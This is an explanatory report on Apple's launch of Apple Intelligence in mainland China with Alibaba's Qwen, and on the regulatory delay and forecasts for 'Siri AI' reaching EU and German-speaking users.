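The unnamed source told Reuters in July that Apple's features would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). Techlicious' *China Clears Apple Intelligence for Launch on iPhones* says Baidu also confirmed it was working with Apple. The narrower role in the table comes from *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr.

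In mainland China, Qwen takes the place of ChatGPT. Siri can pass questions to Qwen, and users can ask it about a photo, a PDF file or a presentation. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that users choose whether to turn the connection on and the phone asks for permission before sending anything to Qwen. Alibaba says it will not train its models on these exchanges.

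### From registration to release

Much of the older Apple Intelligence software was ready well before Apple had permission to offer it. In spring 2026, Apple switched it on in China by mistake, without a licence, according to heise's *Apple Intelligence: False start in China, new Siri only with iOS 27?*. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the delay came from "compliance costs", not slow research and development.

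The Cyberspace Administration registered Apple's on-device service for iPhones in July, along with systems from Chinese phone makers. In August, Apple published a guide to connecting Qwen to Siri on Macs in mainland China and withdrew it less than a day later (MacRumors, *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI*, 2026).

Apple needed a second clearance before it could release the features on iPhones. Phones sold in China require a network access licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the ministry had to add the AI models to it. *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (Ma, 2026) reports that the folding iPhone Duo completed its licence renewal on 29 September. The updated records list filing numbers for Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models. Apple's number appears to include a date, 16 June 2025. If so, Apple's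 filing was more than a year old when the regulator announced the registration.

Bloomberg reported on 14 October that Apple planned to launch Apple Intelligence in China in December without Siri AI, according to *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI* (Mendes, 2026). Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai the next day that Apple Intelligence had approval but that the first release would not include the AI-powered Siri. Apple formally announced the December date on 31 October, and developers in China began testing on 4 November, Beijing time.

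The mainland Chinese version has 18 AI features, including live translation, writing tools, notification summaries and the removal of unwanted objects from photos. Siri gets a new look, accepts typed requests and follows a conversation better, according to ifeng's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026). Siri still cannot search a user's messages for a restaurant or work across several apps. Most of these features date from the first two years of Apple Intelligence.

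Shanghai's cyberspace regulator then registered the service for tablets and laptops, Reuters reported on 9 November. Apple gave no launch date for those devices, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still described the iPad and Mac as awaiting approval. That description may be out of date, or Apple may need a further clearance.

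The research firm Omdia estimates that more than 110 million iPhones in China can run the new features. Apple had not obviously suffered without them. Techlicious, citing Reuters, reported that Apple's shipments in China grew 24.4 per cent in the last quarter before the July registration.

### Why Siri AI is still left out

In July, 9to5Mac expected the agreement with Apple's Chinese partners to bring the new Siri to China sooner. Neither Apple nor the regulators have explained why the first release excludes China, but how Siri AI works suggests some likely reasons.

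The July registration covers an on-device service. Siri AI also needs Apple's servers, and its models build on Google's technology. To offer it in China, Apple would probably have to run the server models in Chinese data centres and get them through the security assessment, or replace them with models from a Chinese company. The announced partnership replaces ChatGPT with Qwen as an optional extra, but does not replace Siri AI's core models.

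MacDailyNews says, without giving a source, that the mainland version sends cloud requests to local servers instead of Private Cloud Compute. If this is right, Apple could no longer rely on its own server design and would have to decide whether it could still promise that nobody can see users' data.

Timing may be a simpler reason. Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026, when the application for the older features was already well advanced. Adding a new assistant with new models could have delayed the whole release.

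Apple may already be preparing a mainland version. On 7 November, the Chinese technology site IT Home relayed a claim from an X account that the first 27.3 beta contains a setting called "LinwoodChinaMainland", which helps determine whether Siri AI can run in mainland China. The setting is reportedly off, and turning it on would not be enough to make Siri AI work there. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and companies often write code long before they use it, so the setting is weak evidence of when Siri AI might launch there.

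### Devices bought in China and used abroad

iPhones bought in mainland China currently have no Apple Intelligence, but they will get the mainland version from December. Owners of supported models will not have to buy new iPhones, according to Apple's support page.

As ifanr understands the new rules, a device gets the mainland version if any one of these applies:

- Its owner bought it in mainland China.
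- It is in mainland China and its Apple account has a billing address there.
- It is in mainland China and has no Apple account signed in.

The first condition applies wherever the device is used, so someone who bought an iPhone in Shanghai and now lives in London will not have Siri AI, even with a British account. MacDailyNews also reports that phones sold in the mainland, whose model numbers end in CH/A, keep the local version abroad.

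The rules are less clear for someone with a mainland account who bought their phone in, say, Singapore. According to Apple's support page in August, the restriction applied to such a phone only while it was in mainland China. But ifanr says that a phone on the mainland version stays on that version when the owner leaves the country. Apple's page is the more reliable source, though it predates the new version.

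### Chinese-language support, Hong Kong and Taiwan

Apple Intelligence has supported Simplified Chinese since spring 2025, more than a year before Apple could offer the service in mainland China. During that time, people who read Simplified Chinese in Singapore or Canada could use it. Siri AI does not yet support the language anywhere, so even if regulators approved it now, most people in mainland China would still have to wait for a version they could comfortably use.

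Apple has promised to add Traditional Chinese, the standard script in Hong Kong and Taiwan, to Siri AI by the end of 2026, but this will not make the assistant available in mainland China. A Mac owner in Beijing will not be able to get it by switching the computer to Traditional Chinese, just as switching to English does not work now.

Apple's June announcement refers only to "China", but the support page limits the restriction to "China mainland", so it does not cover Hong Kong or Taiwan. People there with locally bought devices and local accounts should be able to use Siri AI in English now, and in Traditional Chinese once Apple adds support for it.

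One user's report conflicts with Apple's rule for Hong Kong. In *Apple Intelligence & Siri menu missing on Hong Kong iPhone 16e*, a post on Apple's developer forum about the first test version of iOS 27, a user with a Hong Kong phone and account reported finding neither the new Siri nor any other Apple Intelligence feature. The user suspected a fault in how the system loaded its settings. Such a fault is more plausible than an unannounced exclusion, but the post is a reason to treat Hong Kong's availability as Apple's stated rule rather than something users have widely confirmed.

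For a Hong Kong resident, access to Siri AI can depend more on where they bought their phone than on where they use it. A phone bought in Hong Kong and used with a Hong Kong account should keep Siri AI on a day trip to Shenzhen, but a phone bought in Shenzhen would lack it in both cities.

### How the Chinese and European obstacles differ

| | European Union | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed to launch | No | Yes |
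| Main legal demand | Equal access for rival assistants | Registration, security assessment and control of content |
| Regulators' main concern | Competition | Content, security and data |

Apple cannot lawfully release Siri AI in China without clearance from regulators. In the EU, it could release Siri AI on the iPhone without prior approval, but would then risk a fine if it did not give rivals the same access. The Commission can therefore describe Siri AI's absence from the EU as Apple's own decision, while Chinese regulators could not say the same of a service they had not yet cleared.

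Zhang calls Apple's reliance on local partners a "structural concession" that reduces its control over pricing and over how AI works on its phones in China. A European critic might ask why Apple will make room for Alibaba but not for rival assistants in the EU. The Commission wants rival assistants to be able to reach everything that Siri AI can, whereas Alibaba's Qwen receives only the question, document or picture that the user agrees to send. Apple also chose Alibaba, and Chinese regulators are not known to have asked for broader access for it.

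## When the EU and German speakers may get Siri AI

As of 8 December 2026, Apple had given no date for Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads, or for a German version anywhere. The best-known forecast, by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, is that Europeans will wait until about March 2027 at the earliest. Apple has softened its tone towards the Commission since June, but neither side has announced an answer to the question that caused the delay, which is what access rival assistants should get and how soon.

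### The talks since June

When Apple announced the delay on 8 June, it said it was "deeply disappointed" for its EU users. On 30 June Tim Cook, then chief executive, spoke to Henna Virkkunen by video. An EU spokesperson described a "constructive exchange on topics of common interest" and said the work would continue. Stanciuc notes that neither side gave details of any agreement, and suspects they agreed on very little.

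The two sides made more progress that summer on a separate dispute, about how developers may sell iPhone apps outside Apple's App Store and what Apple may charge them. Apple lost a court case on the subject in July, according to Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026). On 18 August, Apple (2026) announced new terms that it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. The new terms, which took effect on 1 October, replaced a fee for each installation of very popular apps with a 5 per cent commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside Apple's store. They also allowed more kinds of organisation to run alternative app stores.

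The settlement shows that the two sides can agree on terms that include a security check, though it does not cover Siri AI. Apple still reviews every app distributed outside its store for serious threats. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the new terms and said the Commission would monitor how Apple applied them, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). Apple could propose a similar review for rival assistants, though they would be harder to check than ordinary apps.

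The settlement also took a long time. Apple announced the disputed installation fee in January 2024 and dropped it about two and a half years later, after a €500 million fine in a related part of the dispute. Xinhua observes that each time Apple changed its rules to satisfy the EU, it added new terms that helped it keep its market position. If Apple handles Siri AI the same way, the Commission may reject several offers before accepting one.

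Apple changed its wording on Siri AI in the EU on 13 October, the day it presented HomeView. mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026) quotes a new sentence, in German, about working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. Its author, Oliver Schwuchow, found the word "constructively" slightly hopeful because Apple had sounded harsher in June. But the change was small, since both sides had already called their June video call constructive. Apple repeated the statement two weeks later, when it released Siri AI in five more languages.

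The most hopeful report appeared on 2 November. mobiFlip wrote that Malte Kirchner had heard at an Apple event the week before that the outlook was better than Apple's footnote suggested, and had said so in his podcast, *Apfelfunk*. Schwuchow thought the app-store settlement was probably the reason. The evidence is thin, because his article does not identify Kirchner's source or describe any agreement on Siri AI. The settlement was also 11 weeks old by then, and Gurman had made his much gloomier forecast after the settlement.

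John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive in September, spoke about Siri AI in December while opening a centre for software developers in Berlin. He said that Apple was working to make the assistant available to everyone in a way that protected privacy and security. He gave no date and did not say that the Commission had agreed to anything, although the full title of trend's *KI-Siri* (2026), an Austrian news agency report published on 8 December, says that Apple's chief "announces EU launch".

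Apple's position seems to have changed little. Its proposal would let rival companies' AI models answer users' requests without keeping any user data, much as Apple says its own servers work. Apple said in the summer that the Commission had not taken up the proposal but that the offer still stood, and trend mentions no newer proposal.

### Gurman's best case

Gurman made his forecast on 4 October in *Power On*, his Bloomberg newsletter. According to MacRumors' *EU iPhone and iPad Users Could Still Face Months-Long Wait* (2026), he called a delay of around five months the "absolute best-case scenario" and said the wait could be longer while Apple negotiated.

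The March date seems to come from other writers' calculations. Martin (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe ? Pas avant mars 2027 !*, counted five months from the newsletter and arrived at March 2027 and iOS 27.4. If Gurman was counting from Siri AI's public release on 14 September, the five months would end in mid-February. Either way, Gurman was giving the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one. The German writer van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, kept that uncertainty and added that the assistant might not come at all.

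Gurman has a long record of reporting Apple's plans before the company announces them, so his forecast deserves more weight than an ordinary prediction. But the Commission also has to accept whatever Apple offers, and he made the forecast two months ago, before Apple softened its wording.

According to Martin, Gurman also thinks Apple wants its European customers to get frustrated enough to press the authorities to change their position. If he is right, the date depends partly on how long Apple thinks the delay is helping it, which is hard to judge from outside.

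### mobiFlip's guess

Schwuchow's forecast is more specific but less well supported. In mobiFlip's *Apple: Wann Siri AI nach Deutschland kommen könnte* (2026), published on 8 November, he predicts, explicitly as a guess, that Siri AI will leave beta with iOS 27.5 in March 2027 and reach Germany at the same time. His iOS 27.5 is the same spring update as Martin's iOS 27.4. Schwuchow expects the later updates to be numbered one higher than usual because Apple more or less skipped iOS 27.1.

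He thinks Siri AI will start in Germany as a beta, rather than as a finished product in March. He expects the final version to arrive when people are already talking about iOS 28, which Apple would normally present in June.

Schwuchow bases the date on Apple Intelligence, which reached EU iPhones in the spring update of 2025. Gurman may have used the same precedent, because that release also came five months after the American one. If so, the two forecasts are not independent evidence.

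### What happened with Apple Intelligence

In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence from EU iPhones that year because the DMA's interoperability rules might force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, replied that Apple was openly admitting that its AI would disable competition. Despite these concerns, Apple launched Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones nine months later.

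| | Apple Intelligence | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Apple announces the EU delay | June 2024 | June 2026 |
| First public release | 28 October 2024 | 14 September 2026 |
| Macs in the EU | From the first release | From the first release |
| Apple names a month for EU iPhones | 28 October 2024 | Not by 8 December 2026 |
| EU iPhones | 31 March 2025 | No date |
| German | 31 March 2025 | No date |

The dates for Apple Intelligence and Siri AI look similar, but on the day Apple first released Apple Intelligence, it told Europeans when to expect it. By 8 December, 12 weeks after Siri AI's release, Apple still hadn't told them when to expect Siri AI.

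Neither side publicly explained what had solved the problem in 2025. The Commission finished its two specification proceedings on Apple less than two weeks before the launch, but these dealt with connected devices and requests for access, not AI. Apple had also named April as the launch month long before the proceedings ended.

The most likely explanation is that the features were easier to release. EU iPhones got writing tools, notification summaries, image generation and a link to ChatGPT. They did not get the more personal Siri that was supposed to search messages and act inside apps, because Apple had postponed it worldwide earlier that March. Apple could therefore launch in 2025 without settling how much of the same access to messages and apps rivals should have, as it must for Siri AI.

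Apple now has more guidance on what the law requires, which favours a launch. In 2024 it complained that the requirements were uncertain. The Commission has since issued its decision on Android, which does not bind Apple but is a good guide to what the Commission would accept.

Apple has withheld other features from the EU because of the DMA, and not all of them have arrived.

| Feature | Result on EU iPhones |
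|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Arrived five months after the first release |
| Live Translation with AirPods | Arrived after a few months |
| iPhone Mirroring | Still missing after more than two years |
| Visited places in Maps | Still missing after more than a year |

Like iPhone Mirroring, Siri AI needs deep access that Apple does not want to give other companies. But Apple has a much stronger reason to find a solution for Siri AI, because it is Apple's most important new feature and HomeView depends on it, whereas Apple can sell iPhones well without Mirroring.

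### What a March launch would require

To launch all of Siri AI in March, Apple would need something to offer rival assistants by then. As of July, it had reportedly not started building the Trusted System Agent. Apple would also have to be ready before Google, whose main deadline for opening Android is August 2027.

The Commission could instead let Apple launch first under a binding timetable for opening the system to rivals. This would be close to the plan the Commission rejected in June, but fixed dates for each feature would make it easier to defend. Without such a compromise, Siri AI might not reach EU iPhones until June 2028. That date assumes Apple begins work in December 2026, takes the full 18 months it asked for and launches only when rivals have equal access.

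A March launch is therefore possible, but mainly if there is a political compromise or Apple releases a cut-down product. A launch in the second half of 2027, once Google has opened Android, seems at least as plausible.

### Why Germany has to wait for two things

An iPhone owner in Hamburg can't speak German to Siri AI until Apple launches it in the EU and adds the language. As of early December, neither had a date. mobiFlip's *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026) reported in October that German would not come with 27.3. Schwuchow expects 27.3 to be the last major update of the year, which would rule out German in 2026.

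Apple could launch Siri AI in the EU before or after it adds German. If the EU launch came first, the owner in Hamburg could use Siri AI, but not in German. Adding German first would help German speakers on Macs and outside the EU, but not the owner in Hamburg. *Siri AI : votre iPhone en sera privé jusqu'au printemps 2027* (Aymeric, 2026) described the same split for French in October.

In 2025 one update brought both Apple Intelligence and German to EU iPhones. Apple may do the same with Siri AI. If German is late because of the dispute with the Commission, it would probably arrive soon after a settlement, since Apple can finish the technical work during the talks.

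Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden are in the same position as Germany. France, Spain, Portugal and Ireland need only the EU launch. People in Poland or Greece have a longer wait for Siri AI in their own languages, which Apple Intelligence doesn't support at all yet.

### A reduced version for the EU

Apple could also launch Siri AI in the EU without the disputed functions, as Schwuchow suggests, which would reduce the access rivals could claim.

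Such a version could still hold a conversation, search the web, help with writing and answer questions about a photo, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already do all this on EU iPhones. EU owners would get a better Siri, but not the personal search or the new connections to other companies' apps. Apple would also lose some bargaining power, because people who had part of Siri AI would probably complain less about missing the rest.

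Apple makes regional versions when it has to, as it has for mainland China. In the EU, it could add each missing function as it opens that function to rivals, but it has not said it is considering this.

Even after a full launch of Siri AI, iPhone owners in the EU could always be a few features behind. Schwuchow wonders whether the new Siri functions he expects in iOS 28 would also stay out of the EU at first. They may well, because each function that uses a new part of the iPhone could restart the same argument.

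### Signs that a launch is near

The clearest sign of a launch would be a date from Apple. Apple gave about five months' notice for Apple Intelligence, and the notice for a March launch would already have to be shorter. In November, Schwuchow thought Apple might still confirm a 2027 launch before the end of the year.

Developers may see evidence of an EU launch earlier. Other companies need technical documents and test software to connect their assistants to the iPhone, and the Commission's 2025 measures require Apple to let developers comment on a proposed solution before completing it. Publication of those documents would be far better evidence than another statement about constructive talks. Apple would probably also lift its ban on testing Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, and HomeView might appear in European shops.

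New specification proceedings would be a more mixed sign. They would give Apple a clear list of what to build, but the Commission took about six months to finish each earlier set, for Apple and for Google. At that pace, proceedings opened in January 2027 would end around July.

German speakers can look for early signs in Apple's beta versions. French appeared in a beta in mid-September and reached the public about six weeks later, and the four languages planned for 27.3 are on a similar schedule. In 2025, the update that brought German and the EU launch was in beta for 38 days. If Apple is aiming for the end of March 2027, German and EU support should appear in a beta by late February.
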